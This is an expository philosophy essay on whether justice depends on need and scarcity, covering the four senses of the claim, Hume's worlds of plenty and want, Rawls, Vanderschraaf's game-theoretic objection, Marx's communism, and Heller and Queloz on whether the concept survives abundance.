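# Whether justice and other moral concepts depend on human need and scarcity, and whether beings unlike us could share them

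## The claim that justice depends on need and scarcity

Justice is the part of morality that concerns what people owe one another, such as fair shares, respect for property, kept promises and equal treatment. Several philosophers have argued that it applies only to creatures who need things, cannot all have what they need, and can help or hurt each other. Others think it applies to anyone who can reason. Philosophers often argue about this using imagined beings such as gods, talking lions and Martians, but the claim that justice depends on need and scarcity starts from ordinary situations.

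Suppose twelve households share a well that gives sixty buckets a day, and each would like ten. One family gets up before dawn and draws fifteen, and the neighbours call this unfair. Their complaint depends on several facts. They and their animals fall ill without the water. The well can give each household five buckets, which is enough to get by on, but not ten. The neighbours care about one another somewhat, but no household would gladly go thirsty for the rest. And each household can harm the others and has reason to fear being harmed in return. If the well had been full, the family would have seemed greedy or a little odd, but nobody would have lost anything. If it had held only two buckets, talk of equal shares might soon have stopped. Conditions of this kind, chiefly moderate scarcity and limited generosity, are called the circumstances of justice.

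### Four claims about the well

Such examples lead easily to the claim that justice depends on need and scarcity, but "depends" can mean at least four things, and the arguments for one of them are often poor arguments for another.

The origin claim is that people came to have the concept of justice because they faced need and scarcity. David Hume gave the classic version. Queloz (2021), in *Ideas as Remedies to Inconveniences*, reads Hume as explaining justice as a practice that people fell into because it solved the problem of conflict over scarce, easily taken goods among people whose generosity weakens quickly beyond family and friends. On this account, nobody had to foresee the solution or make a contract. Hume compared it to two men in a boat who come to row in time without having promised each other anything.

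The use claim holds that the concept of justice is useful only under conditions of need and scarcity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* makes a weaker claim, that people require principles of justice especially where resources cannot fully meet everyone's needs. That wording leaves open whether people also require such principles where resources are sufficient.

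The meaning claim is that the meaning of "justice" depends on need and scarcity, so beings without them could not have the concept. The scope claim is that duties of justice hold only among beings who stand in the right relation of need, power or kind.

Someone can accept the origin claim and reject the use claim. The villagers might first learn to talk of fair shares in a drought, and years later argue over whether their story about an old quarrel is fair to a man long dead. He needs nothing, and accurate stories are not scarce. A defender of the use claim will probably say that this is a stretched or secondary use of "fair". Perhaps it is, but showing this requires an argument about how the word works now, which the history of the drought cannot provide.

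The use claim can also be true while the meaning claim is false. When the rains come, the rota at the well lapses and nobody mentions fairness for months, but the villagers still know what the word means. They could say at once what would be fair if the well sank again. The villagers remember the drought, so a harder case is a visitor from a country of lakes, where no one has ever had to share water or anything else. She has never had occasion to use the concept, but the use claim leaves open whether she could learn it by listening to the neighbours quarrel. Only someone who holds that a word's meaning is nothing beyond the activities in which people use it would consider the question settled. That view leads to Wittgenstein's language-games, his name for speech together with those activities.

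Nor does the meaning claim settle the scope claim. Say that "fair" simply means something about dividing scarce things among those who need them. It might follow that no one can short-change a being with no needs. It would not follow which of the needy count. A traveller collapses beside the well, unconscious, unknown to anyone and unable to help or harm the village. She needs water as much as any householder. Soran Reader, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, is a useful example, because she holds both that nobody can understand moral obligation without reference to needs and that a need makes an actual moral demand only within a moral relationship. To cover strangers in emergencies she counts even a brief encounter as a relationship. The encyclopedia's objection is that with an unconscious victim "encounter" can mean no more than being physically near, in which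 case need alone seems to create the duty. Reader's critics could share her view of what obligation means and still reject her limit on who has a claim. (The duty in question is one of rescue, which some philosophers would keep apart from justice, but the gap between the two claims is the same.)

### Need and want

Each of the four claims uses the word "need", which ordinary speech uses loosely. We say that a villager needs a longer rope, a match for his pipe, and water. In his essay "Claims of Need", first published in 1985, David Wiggins distinguished two senses of the word. In the instrumental sense, a person needs whatever their purpose requires, whatever that purpose is. An arsonist needs a match in this sense, though nobody has a reason to give him one. In the absolute sense, Wiggins wrote, "the purpose is already fixed" by the meaning of the word itself, and a person needs what she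 must have to avoid harm. Brandon, in *The Philosophy of Need*, illustrates the difference with a woman who needs $200 to buy a dress. She does not need the dress, so there is also a sense in which she does not need the $200.

The "must" can be made more exact. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, restates Wiggins's account in terms of possible futures. Take a time *t*, and consider all the ways the world could realistically go on from *t*, given its history so far and the laws of nature. At *t*, a person needs to have *x* at time *t*₁ if and only if there is some time *t*₂ for which two things are true:

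- in at least one of those futures she is unharmed at *t*₂;
- in every one of those futures in which she is unharmed at *t*₂, she has *x* at *t*₁.

Neither *t*₁ nor *t*₂ may fall before *t*. For example, on Monday a villager needs water on Wednesday, because she has water on Wednesday in every feasible future in which she is well on Friday. She does not need lemonade, because in some of those futures she drinks none.

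Wiggins also excluded futures that involve morally unacceptable acts, so a person needs money for shoes partly because stealing them would be wrong. Anyone who wants to explain justice by need has to drop this restriction, because otherwise rules about property already help determine what people need, and the explanation is circular. The account survives the change, since, as Colton points out, its constraints can be tighter or looser for different purposes.

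Wanting is different from needing. A plant needs sunlight but wants nothing, and a person can need a vitamin she has never heard of. In *Knowledge of Need*, McLeod (2011) denies that anyone feels a need. People feel thirst, which is related to the need for water roughly as pain is related to the disease that causes it. Thirst can also occur without a need to drink, since someone with a stomach injury may be desperately thirsty and need not to drink. *Lacking, needing, and wanting* (2023) dissents from the usual view that wants and needs are distinct. It defines wanting as lacking something one needs, where a thing's needs follow from what it is to be a good thing of its kind. If that were right, a being with no needs would have no wants either, and it would be hard to see what it could ask of anyone. On the more usual view, a being could want a great deal without needing any of it.

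The distinction between needs and wants also affects what counts as scarcity. Hume measured scarcity against "the wants and desires of men", and satisfying those takes much more than meeting needs (though "want" in his day could also mean a lack). The dawn family might want fifteen buckets for its roses. A village can have enough for every need but not for every want, so the claim that justice disappears with scarcity means something different depending on which measure is used.

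Brian Barry doubted that need deserves any special place, because he thought "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to Y" and all the moral interest lies in Y. Wiggins replies that with absolute needs, avoiding harm is already part of the idea of need, not a further end. Brandon sides with Barry on the language. He thinks that when speakers name no purpose, hearers assume it is survival or avoiding harm, since those are the only purposes they can guess without knowing the person. This dispute makes little difference to the question about justice, because both sides agree that the serious cases involve harm. A reader who prefers Barry's view can replace "beings with needs" with "beings that come to harm without certain things".

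Writers disagree more deeply about where harm begins. Elizabeth Anscombe tied need to flourishing, others tie it to a minimally decent life, and Colton argues from everyday talk that it should be tied to a life that is going well. According to *Basic needs in normative contexts*, most researchers reserve the term "basic need" for cases of serious harm, which need not mean death and can include going without clothing or learning. Lay people seem to be less strict. In the survey study *Broad, subjective, relative*, participants were divided over whether avoiding harm is what makes a need basic, gave more support to flourishing, and denied that basic needs must be the same for everyone. Wiggins's sense of need is therefore better taken as a refinement of common usage than as a description of it. Setting the threshold higher also makes scarcity harder to abolish, because a village with plenty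 of water may still lack much of what its people require to flourish.

Colton also objects that the account overlooks danger. People need seat belts and vaccinations even though, with luck, they would be fine without them. Being vulnerable to harm gives beings like us needs even before any harm occurs.

A need does not go away when someone meets it. A person who has just woken from a good night's sleep still needs sleep in general. Philosophers call this a dispositional need, as distinct from an occurrent need, which is a need for something now. Villagers beside a full well have no shortage of water but still need it, whereas a being that could not be thirsty would not. Arguments about justice without scarcity and arguments about justice without need are therefore about different cases.

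### Thin and thick concepts

The meaning claim is about the content of moral concepts, and some moral concepts have more descriptive content than others. "Good", "right" and "ought" are thin concepts, which evaluate or direct but describe little or nothing. "Cruel", "selfish" and "courageous" are thick, meaning that they describe as well as evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that not every bad act can count as selfish, because a selfish act must also give the agent some priority over other people. Bernard Williams, who coined the term in 1985, described the use of thick concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". His examples included treachery and brutality, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*.

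"Just" seems to be a thick concept, with descriptive content as well as evaluative. Digging a second well would be good, but it would not make the dawn family's fifteen buckets a fair share. If "just" has descriptive content, the meaning claim is that this content includes the idea that something needed and scarce is at stake, much as "selfish" includes the idea of putting oneself first. An opponent can agree that the concept is thick but describe its content differently, for instance as giving each his due, with no mention of thirst or shortage. The meaning claim is much harder to support for thin concepts, since it is difficult to find anything about water or bodies in "ought". Beings unlike us might therefore share our thin concepts but lack some of our thick ones.

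Saying that a being "lacks" justice is ambiguous. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a concept, but a modest standard would be the ability to tell clear cases from clear non-cases and to see what follows from each. The visitor from the lake country may meet that standard but have no occasion to use the concept at home. A villager's baby does not meet it, but the concept still applies to her, since she can get less than her fair share of the water. People can also understand a concept and refuse to use it. Many people who reject a certain sexual morality understand the word "lewd" but will not call anything lewd. So if a people never spoke of justice, we could not tell from that alone whether they lacked the concept, had no occasion to use it, or had considered and rejected it.

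### Why philosophers imagine other beings

The main rival view, most famously defended by Immanuel Kant, is that morality binds rational beings because they are rational, whatever they need. On this view, drought and thirst affect which actions are just but do not help explain why justice binds anyone.

It is hard to decide between the two by observation, because every known human being gets thirsty, can be injured and lives among people of limited kindness. The features that might matter always occur together. Queloz finds the same difficulty in Hume. If no society can last without justice, then every society in the historical record already has it, and we have no record of life before it. Hume turned instead to a state of nature, which he called "a mere philosophical fiction". Philosophers can extend this method by imagining beings whose lives lack one human feature, such as scarcity, need,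 or the power to hurt and be hurt, but are otherwise as much like ours as possible. Readers can then ask whether justice would disappear along with that feature.

These cases cannot always remove one feature without removing another. A body that nothing could injure, for example, would presumably not need food either. The people judging the cases also have needs, and may read their own circumstances into the story without noticing. Even so, the cases can count against particular claims. Beings without scarcity who still had real disputes about justice would count against the use claim, and beings without needs who could follow such a dispute would count against the meaning claim. A being outside the favoured relation whom others could nonetheless treat unjustly would count against the scope claim. The origin claim is harder to test this way because it is about what happened among actual people.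 A fiction can show how scarcity might have led them to rules of justice, but showing that it did requires other evidence.

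## Hume's worlds of plenty and of extreme want

Hume set out his theory of justice in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), and added most of his imagined cases in *Of Justice*, a section of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). In both works, "justice" mainly means respecting other people's possessions and keeping promises, which is narrower than fair treatment in general.

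### The ordinary condition

Hume starts from how poorly equipped humans are to meet their needs. A lion needs a lot of meat but is strong enough to catch it, and a sheep is weak but lives on grass. Humans need food, clothing and shelter and are bad at getting any of them alone. They do much better together because they can combine their strength, specialise, and help one another through bad luck.

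Living together, however, makes people's possessions insecure. A thief can use what he takes, since a stolen coat keeps him as warm as it kept its owner, and there are never enough possessions to satisfy everyone. Nobody can take away the pleasures of another person's mind, and an attacker who ruins someone's health or strength cannot use it himself.

People's natural feelings do not solve the problem. Hume thought that philosophers exaggerated human selfishness, and he pointed out that most heads of families spend most of their money on their wives and children. But a man devoted to his family and indifferent to strangers has a motive to take the strangers' corn. People judging by their untrained moral opinions would even support him, because they blame anyone who puts a stranger before their own relations.

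Hume's remedy is a convention that people fall into without a contract, as two rowers fall into pulling together. Each person leaves others' goods alone provided that they leave his alone, and repeated experience of the trouble theft causes makes everyone more confident that the rest will do the same. Hume says people have the ideas of justice, property and right only once this convention exists.

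### Removing one condition at a time

Poets had already described a world without this problem. In their golden age, the rivers flowed with wine and milk, the weather was so mild that nobody needed a house, and avarice and cruelty were unknown. Hume agreed with the poets that people in such a world would not distinguish "mine" from "thine". But the story removes scarcity and selfishness together, so it doesn't show whether removing one would be enough. Hume thought removing either would be enough, and in the *Enquiry* he considers each case separately.

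Hume first describes a world where nature gives everyone, without any work, as much as he could want or imagine. If someone takes my apple, I can reach for another just as good. I lose nothing that a rule against taking could protect, so nobody would have a reason to invent one. Hume concludes that the "cautious, jealous virtue of justice" would never have occurred to anyone. He supports this with real cases, such as the air, which nobody owns. People treat land the same way in fertile countries with few inhabitants, and where land is plentiful but water is hard to find, they may own the water and leave the land in common.

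The argument works well for apples, but less well for things that nothing can replace, such as a dead mother's ring. It also leaves out malice. Tebble (2016), in *On the Circumstances of Justice*, cites Jonathan Harrison's objection that people with everything they wanted would still need rules to protect them from one another if they were sometimes malevolent. Hume's description of plenty mentions friendship and good conversation, so he seems to have assumed that malice would be rare. Tebble adds a case without malice, in which one religious group must build a certain temple, a second requires that only its own temple be built, and a third forbids temples altogether. An endless supply of stone would not settle their dispute. Hume could answer that the dispute is not about property, but then plenty makes only the rules of property useless, and other rules of justice may still be needed.

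Hume also imagines a world where goods are as scarce as they are now but everyone cares about everyone else as much as about himself. I would not need my neighbour to promise me help, because he would already want to give it. He would hold back only if helping hurt him more than it benefited me, and in that case I would not want his help. We would not need fences either. Hume thinks that families come close to this condition, and that marriage comes closer still, since the law treats a couple's goods as undivided. The example of marriage is weaker than he suggests, because a wife who may not own property has no separate goods whether or not her husband loves her, and Hume himself remarks a few pages later that men in many nations have made women incapable of owning property.

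At the opposite extreme, a society may have so little that most of its members will die however carefully they share and save. Hume says it is no crime after a shipwreck to grab whatever will keep you afloat, no matter who owned it, and that people starving in a besieged city will not let themselves die to respect the rules of property. Those rules exist to keep people safe and society in order, which they cannot do in these conditions. Hume also notes that governments open private granaries without the owners' consent when food is short, and he asks whether it would be criminal for a crowd in a famine to divide the bread equally by force. This example suggests that the rules of property can lapse while people still care about fair shares. Hume says only that an equal division would not be wrong, but if all justice had lapsed, it would be hard to explain why he chose an equal one.

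In the last case, a good man falls among ruffians, far from any government. Goods are no scarcer than usual and he is as decent as ever, but nobody around him will follow any rule. He may take the nearest sword or shield, whoever owns it, because his restraint would no longer protect him or anyone else. The case shows that justice depends on other people following its rules, as well as on scarcity and limited generosity, because one person has little reason to follow a rule alone even if everyone would benefit from following it together.

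### An artificial virtue

Hume concludes that justice is an artificial virtue, meaning that it depends on human conventions. His *Treatise of Human Nature* gives a separate argument for this just before it discusses scarcity. We praise actions for the motives behind them. The motive that makes an action virtuous cannot simply be the wish to act virtuously, because that explanation would be circular. So every virtue requires some other motive, such as a parent's affection in the care of children.

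Hume then asks what motive a man has to repay a loan. Keeping the money is often in his self-interest. Concern for the public cannot be the motive, since the loan may be secret and most people who pay their debts are not thinking about the public. Kindness to the lender cannot be the motive either, since the lender may be an enemy, or a miser who will never use the money. No natural motive covers every case in which repayment is due, so Hume infers that people acquire the motive through upbringing and convention.

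In later paragraphs, also included in the extract published as *Justice*, Hume admits that a single just act, such as returning a fortune to a miser, can harm the public. The benefit comes from the whole system of stable possession, which people can have only if they follow general rules even when a particular result is bad. A kind act, by contrast, usually does some good on its own.

Hume thinks the rules of justice are artificial but not arbitrary. Human beings are an inventive species, he argues, and an invention can be called natural when it is so obvious and so necessary. He is even willing to call these rules laws of nature, if "nature" covers whatever is common to our species. The *Enquiry* gives examples of rules that would fail. Giving the most property to the most virtuous would lead to endless quarrels, because people cannot agree on who the most virtuous are. Hume also rejects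 strict equality, because differences in skill and effort would soon upset it and only a tyranny could keep restoring it. That second argument is open to dispute, but it shows that he thinks we should judge such rules by how well they would work for people like us.

The political philosopher David Estlund accepts that convention must settle many details of property, as it settles which side of the road to drive on. But in *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?* (2016), he argues that people cannot also have invented the standard that separates acceptable property systems from unacceptable ones. Hume would presumably say that this standard is usefulness. Estlund thinks usefulness to everyone is the wrong test, because justice may require an arrangement that does not benefit the powerful.

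### Two people who can respect or seize

A small example shows why Hume's extremes differ from moderate scarcity. Two neighbours each have some goods, and each must either respect the other's goods or try to seize them. The numbers measure how well each neighbour does.

| | Moderate scarcity | Plenty | Extreme want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both respect | 3 each | 3 each | 0 each |
| One seizes, the other respects | seizer 5, other 0 | 3 each | seizer 1, other 0 |
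| Both seize | 1 each | 3 each | 0.5 each |

Under moderate scarcity, each neighbour does better by seizing the other's goods, whether or not the other seizes his. He gets 5 instead of 3 if the other respects his goods, and 1 instead of 0 if the other seizes them. If both reason this way, each ends up with 1. A rule that got both to hold back would give each of them 3, a gain of 2.

In plenty, both neighbours get 3 whatever they do, so a rule would make no difference. The numbers for extreme want can be read as chances of survival. Suppose each neighbour has half the food that one person needs to live. If both respect the other's share, both starve. If only one seizes the other's share, he lives and the other dies. If both seize, they fight, and each has an even chance of living. A rule of respect for property would take away their only chance of survival. A fair procedure might still be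 useful. Drawing lots would also give each an even chance, and it would be better than fighting if the fight might injure the winner.

The same table can show how much generosity would make a rule unnecessary under moderate scarcity. Suppose a man values his neighbour's gains at *w* times his own. If the neighbour respects his goods, respecting the neighbour's goods is worth 3 + 3*w* to him and seizing them is worth 5, so he has no reason to seize once *w* reaches two thirds. At that level, even if the neighbour seizes, he still does better by respecting. Hume's perfectly generous people, for whom *w* is 1, therefore need no rule. In this example, "limited generosity" means a *w* below two thirds.

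A rule that would help both neighbours may still fail, because each gains by breaking it. If they meet only once, both will seize. Hume, however, was describing people who live side by side for years. Suppose that they face the same choice again and again, and that each respects the other's goods until one of them seizes, after which both seize for ever. Let *d* be how much the next round counts compared with this one. It may be below 1 because people are impatient, or because one of them may move away. Respecting is at least as good as seizing if

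3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … ≥ 5 + *d* + *d*² + …

The seizer gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round. If each round counts for *d* times as much as the one before, his losses are worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) in total. The rule holds if that total is at least the 2 he gained, which is true exactly when *d* is at least ½. When *d* is ½, the losses are worth 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which adds up to 2.

Repetition does not help in extreme want, even if the neighbours could survive to choose again. Keeping the rule gives each of them 0 in every round, and seizing gives at least 0.5, so no threat could make the rule worth keeping. Repetition also does not guarantee a good result under moderate scarcity. If each neighbour expects the other to seize every time, neither gains by being the only one to hold back, as with the good man among the ruffians.

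### Rawls's circumstances of justice

The phrase "circumstances of justice" comes from John Rawls, who restated Hume's conditions in section 22 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He described them as the "normal conditions under which human cooperation is both possible and necessary". The objective conditions are that many people live together in one territory, they are similar enough in strength and intelligence that none can dominate the rest, each is vulnerable to attack, and resources are moderately scarce. The subjective conditions concern the people themselves. They have their own plans of life, which lead them to make competing claims, and their limited knowledge and judgement lead them to differ in religion, philosophy and politics.

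Rawls thought that his summary added nothing essential to Hume's, but he used it for a different purpose. Hume wanted to explain how people came to have rules of property and why they approve of obeying them, while Rawls wanted to know which principles would make a society's institutions just. He imagined people choosing those principles without knowing their own place in society, but knowing that the circumstances of justice hold, so that they would choose principles for people with competing claims on limited goods. According to Tebble, justice for Hume is the virtue of people who follow the rules, and for Rawls it is what makes the rules themselves just.

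Rawls agreed that saints who all served one clearly defined ideal would have no disputes about justice. But he thought that saints with different ideals could disagree as sharply as people with selfish interests. On Tebble's reading, disagreement about how to live gives rise to questions of justice in Rawls's account, as limited generosity does in Hume's. Tebble goes further and argues that scarcity then explains nothing, because the disagreement would continue in a world of plenty. That seems too strong. The temple dispute shows that not every question of justice requires scarcity, but scarcity can still be why one arises between two farmers who disagree only about who gets the water.

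### Vanderschraaf's objection

In *The circumstances of justice* (2006), Peter Vanderschraaf denies that the standard conditions are either sufficient or necessary for justice. He gives two situations in which they all hold but no justice exists between the parties. One is Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people without a government fall into a war of all against all. The other is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither did. The neighbours who meet only once under moderate scarcity are in a prisoner's dilemma. Their generosity is limited and neither is stronger than the other, but both will seize.

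To show that the conditions are not necessary either, Vanderschraaf uses C. D. Broad's example of a shipwreck, which Tebble also discusses. The survivors are perfectly selfless, and each is tempted to leave what little food there is for the others. If they all do this, they all starve, so they need an agreement to divide the food. He concludes that justice requires a moderate conflict of interests, whether the interests are selfish or not. However, these survivors differ from Hume's generous people. The survivors put others ahead of themselves, so each wants a different person to eat. Hume's people weigh everyone's interests equally, and Hume says explicitly that each would refuse a sacrifice that harmed the giver more than it helped others. They might still need to coordinate, but they would have no conflicting aims to settle.

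In place of the standard conditions Vanderschraaf proposes two that use the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only his own. In a strict equilibrium, anyone who changed alone would do worse. His conditions are:

- the parties are in a game with several strict equilibria, and in each of these at least one party gets less than the most he could get;
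- it is common knowledge (everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on) that each is rational and does her part in a strict equilibrium where nobody gets the most she could.

Two households at a well that gives ten buckets a day would fit this description. Each claims three, five or seven buckets. If the claims total ten or less, each household takes what it claimed, and if they total more, the households fight, spill most of the water and get one bucket each. The three strict equilibria are seven and three, five and five, and three and seven. Each household prefers the one that gives it seven. If both know that both will claim five, each gives up two buckets it might have hoped for, and Vanderschraaf's second condition also holds. His idea is that justice requires everyone to give up something so that others can have more of what they need and want.

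His later chapter, *The Circumstances of Justice*, restates the conditions. The parties must be able to reach any of several optimal conventions if they all contribute to a shared gain, and anyone who contributes must risk being let down by the rest. The chapter presents this as closer to Hume's original account than the version philosophers usually attribute to him. That seems right, since Hume said that our restraint depends on expecting others to restrain themselves too, and his good man among ruffians has no reason for restraint once he can't expect it of them. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore a good objection to an account that lists only scarcity, limited generosity and rough equality, but a weaker objection to Hume's own.

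### Which of the four claims Hume supports

Hume says that justice derives its origin "only" from people's selfishness and limited generosity, together with nature's scanty provision for their wants. His argument shows how these conditions could have led people to adopt rules of property, and it is hard to see why they would have wanted such rules in a world of plenty. But "only" is harder to defend if justice covers more than property. The temple builders, for example, might have invented fair procedures to settle their quarrel without ever having been short of anything.

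Hume's case for the claim that justice depends on its usefulness is strongest when the claim is limited to property and promises. Estlund, however, separates the conditions in which people need social rules of justice from those in which the standard of justice applies. He imagines a people who have internalized their old rules so deeply that they would keep them without the threat of punishment, even if others stopped. They no longer need the rules, but their interests still conflict, and it still makes sense to call their way of settling those conflicts just. They need not be morally defective either. In another of his cases, several people each have a dying parent, there is only one dose of the cure, and nobody is at fault for wanting it. Estlund grants that justice would not apply if nothing put people at odds, which is close to what Hume says about perfect generosity. On this view, justice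 has a use wherever aims or judgements conflict, and scarcity is one common cause of such conflict.

Some of Hume's language also suggests the meaning claim. He writes that if you make justice useless you "totally destroy its essence", and that the people of the golden age lacked the notion of it. But Hume also says that plenty would destroy the idea of justice only because it would make justice useless. This explains why people in plenty would not have invented the idea, but it leaves open whether they could learn it, as with the visitor from the lake country. Rawls compares justice to courage, which people would have no occasion for if nothing threatened life or limb. People who had always been safe could presumably still follow a story about a brave sailor. Hume does call property "unintelligible" to anyone who has not first understood justice, but that makes the concept of property depend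 on the concept of justice, not on scarcity.

The worlds of plenty and want lend little support to the scope claim. They change everyone's situation at once, so they cannot show that some people are owed justice while others are not. The ruffians come closest, since Hume says they no longer deserve the good man's concern, but he bases this on their conduct, not on a lack of power or need. Elsewhere in the *Enquiry* he does exclude rational creatures too weak to resist us and a species whose members need nobody else, but those exclusions require further premises about power and company. Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum have criticised Hume for treating justice as a bargain for mutual advantage, which would leave out anyone with nothing to offer. Hope (2010) replies that Hume's circumstances of justice do not contain that idea. If Hope is right, someone could accept everything Hume says about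 plenty and want and still hold that we owe justice to people who can do nothing for us.

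## Marx's society without scarcity

The people of Hume's golden age never needed rules of justice, so they never invented any. Karl Marx described people who would start out with such rules and later outgrow them. His case raises the new question of what would happen to the concept of justice among people who already have it but no longer need the rules.

### The two phases of communism

Marx's fullest remarks on a society without scarcity are in the *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, notes he wrote in 1875 on the draft platform of a German workers' party. The draft demanded a fair distribution of what labour produces, with equal right for everyone. Marx objected that employers also call the existing distribution fair, and that they are correct by the standards of a capitalist economy. He then described how a communist society would share out goods in each of its two phases.

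In the first phase, society sets aside what it needs for new machinery, schools, health care and people who cannot work. Each worker gets a certificate for the hours he has worked, less his contribution to these funds, and exchanges it for goods that took that many hours to make. Nobody can live off owning a factory. Marx thought this an advance, but he said the workers would still live under "bourgeois right", because they would still exchange equal amounts of labour, much as buyers and sellers do in a market.

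Equal right of this kind has unequal results. Suppose two bakers each work forty hours and receive certificates for thirty. One lives alone and has thirty hours' worth of goods to himself. The other supports a partner and four children, so each member of his family has five hours' worth. A stronger baker who can work longer receives more certificates than either. Marx did not think a better formula would solve the problem. A right applies one standard to people who differ in many ways, so it can take only one aspect of them into account, in this case their work.

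The higher phase of communism begins when people want work for its own sake, nobody is tied for life to one narrow job, and cooperative production yields far more than before. Marx wrote that only then can society cross "the narrow horizon of bourgeois right" and adopt the slogan "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs!"

### Whether Marx thought justice would disappear

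In *Marx and Justice* (1982), the philosopher Allen Buchanan takes Marx to mean that communism would remove the circumstances of justice, or at least reduce them so much that they no longer shaped social life. On this reading, if a society needs principles of justice, its way of producing things is flawed. In *Marxism and Morality* (1985), Steven Lukes finds two kinds of morality in Marxism. A morality of right sets the terms on which people with competing claims can live together, and a morality of emancipation aims to free them from the conditions that make them compete. Marx scorned talk of right but relied on the ideal of emancipation.

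Neither Lukes nor Buchanan endorses the view he attributes to Marx. Lukes argues that people with plenty of goods and goodwill would still have different ideas of how to live and know too little to agree on what to do. Buchanan thinks that even people in a friendly society might want rights, for example to stop the majority from helping them against their will.

It is also unclear whether Marx held the view. "Bourgeois right" may be narrower than justice. Ziyad Husami argued in 1978 that "to each according to his needs" is itself a principle of just distribution, and that Marx thought it better than exchanging equal amounts of labour. The example of the bakers gives him some support, since it is hard to say what is defective about the father's share without some standard of fairness. Allen Wood had argued in 1972 that Marx counted a transaction as just whenever it suited the prevailing way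 of producing things. On this reading, wage labour is just under capitalism, and Marx condemned it on other grounds. But Marx also called the capitalist's gains robbery, which suggests he thought them unjust. G. A. Cohen and Norman Geras both concluded that Marx thought capitalism unjust without realising that he did. That fits his writings better than either simpler reading. The claim that plenty would make justice useless is still worth testing, whether or not Marx held it.

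### Goods that stay scarce

The Hungarian philosopher Agnes Heller (1987), in *Beyond Justice*, points out that abundance and scarcity are relative to needs. A monastery whose monks need very little may have abundance on an income that would leave a town of the same size poor. Heller concludes that a particular way of life could have complete abundance, but that we can't assume abundance when asking how a variety of ways of life could coexist on fair terms. The problem is worse for Marx because he hoped that people under communism would develop all their abilities, and doing so creates new needs, such as a telescope for someone who takes up astronomy.

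People whose needs are all met can still want the same thing, so conflicts could remain even if a defender of Marx is right that a cello is a want, not a need, and that a rich society could meet everyone's needs. Three families may want to live in the only house on a headland, and building more houses will not create another headland. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional" for goods like this, which growth cannot supply to everyone. People who felt secure might care less about sea views, but they would probably still care about which jobs they held, because Marx expected work to become life's chief want. If four players in an orchestra long to conduct it, they can take turns, which is a way of being fair. They can also choose the best conductor, but whoever judges them may judge unfairly.

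A person's attention is limited too, and producing more goods cannot add hours to the day. In *The Price We Pay For Justice*, Timothy Macklem notes that people constantly allocate their time and energy without treating this as a matter of justice. He also thinks that some good things depend on not keeping track of what each person is owed. When his mother was in hospital, she said that the nurses had "dedicated their lives to kindness". Nurses now have to check patients at set intervals and show that each has received what they are owed, and Macklem believes that this displaces some of the kindness his mother noticed.

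His argument makes the hope of outgrowing justice more attractive, because people who stopped asking what was due to them might treat one another better. But Macklem adds that practices which leave room for kindness can also hide abuse. Even if a ward had more than enough nurses, the nurses might all avoid one tedious old man. He could reasonably complain that this was unfair, and he would need the concept of fairness to do so.

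### Fairness where nothing is short

Some disputes about fairness do not involve a shortage of anything. Heller gives the example of a rule under which law schools admit every student with at least 340 marks in the school-leaving examination. Suppose instead that law schools have unlimited places and admit anyone who applies. A teacher who dislikes a student gives her 300 marks for work that deserves 340. The student can still go to law school, and the teacher could have given her the other forty marks without taking any from another student, but the teacher has treated her unfairly.

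Heller's "formal concept of justice" can explain why. She defines it as the "consistent and continuous application of the same norms and rules" to everyone they cover. The students who get 340 marks may have nothing else in common, but the rule makes them equals. This also answers part of Marx's complaint. Applying any standard means considering people from one side, and "to each according to his needs" considers them as beings with needs. If an official with a warehouse full of insulin gave it to some diabetics but refused it to others because he disliked them, he would violate the communist slogan, and it would be natural to call him unjust.

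The young Marx expected that in a better society offenders would punish themselves and other people would absolve them. Heller replies that self-punishment would still involve justice. The offender must believe that he has broken a norm, and must make the punishment fit what he did. The others must agree that he did wrong, or they would think his self-punishment merely stupid. If his neighbours persuaded an innocent man that he was guilty, he would suffer an injustice even if goods were abundant.

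Keeping one's word depends on scarcity only in some cases. *Ideas as Remedies to Inconveniences* explains that Hume's account of promising begins with two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each would gain if they harvested both fields together, but whoever helps first has to trust the other to help later. If food were unlimited, they could let the corn rot and would have no need to promise each other help. But a man who promises to sit with a friend in hospital and goes fishing instead has let her down, even if a dozen other people would gladly have come.

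The defender can say that people under communism would be too good to mark unfairly or break their word. But then justice would disappear because people had changed, and abundance would at most have helped to change them. Heller calls such a change an "anthropological revolution" and thinks the ideal contradicts itself. For her, a righteous person would rather suffer injustice than commit it, so if nobody could do either, nobody would be righteous. Marx could answer that he wanted people to live well together, whether or not they counted as righteous.

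Heller's better argument is that no community or institution can exist without norms. As long as there is a norm, someone may apply it to one person and not to another. People may still need a concept of justice to object to this, even if they no longer need one to divide bread. It is therefore plausible that plenty would make justice useless for questions about wages and most property, but not that it would make justice useless altogether.

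### From no use to no meaning

Heller also claims that if nobody could commit injustice, justice as a concept "makes no sense at all". This seems false, even if all these uses of the concept had disappeared. Nobody has caught smallpox since 1978, but doctors still know what it would be to catch it. Heller herself has to use the concept of injustice to describe her imagined society as one where nobody can commit it. She may mean only that the members of that society could not understand this description. Whether they could depends on whether people can keep or learn a concept they don't need.

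In *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, Queloz (2025) argues that people's concerns, their abilities and limitations, and their circumstances together determine which concepts they need. He imagines a simple creature that cannot move and eats whatever comes within reach. It has to react when prey comes close, but it does not need a concept of food. If it could move, it would soon die unless it distinguished food it could get to from food it could not, so it would be under some pressure to think of food as separate from its own hunger and powers. Similarly, intelligent trees that could watch the world but never act on it would not need the concept of a cause, which people use to work out how to change things.

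Queloz calls the facts that make a concept worth having its "needfulness conditions", and he says they need not be part of the concept's content. If Hume is right, scarcity and limited generosity are needfulness conditions of justice. If they disappeared, the concept would lose its purpose, but its meaning would not necessarily change. Queloz's account therefore supports a version of the use claim but not the meaning claim.

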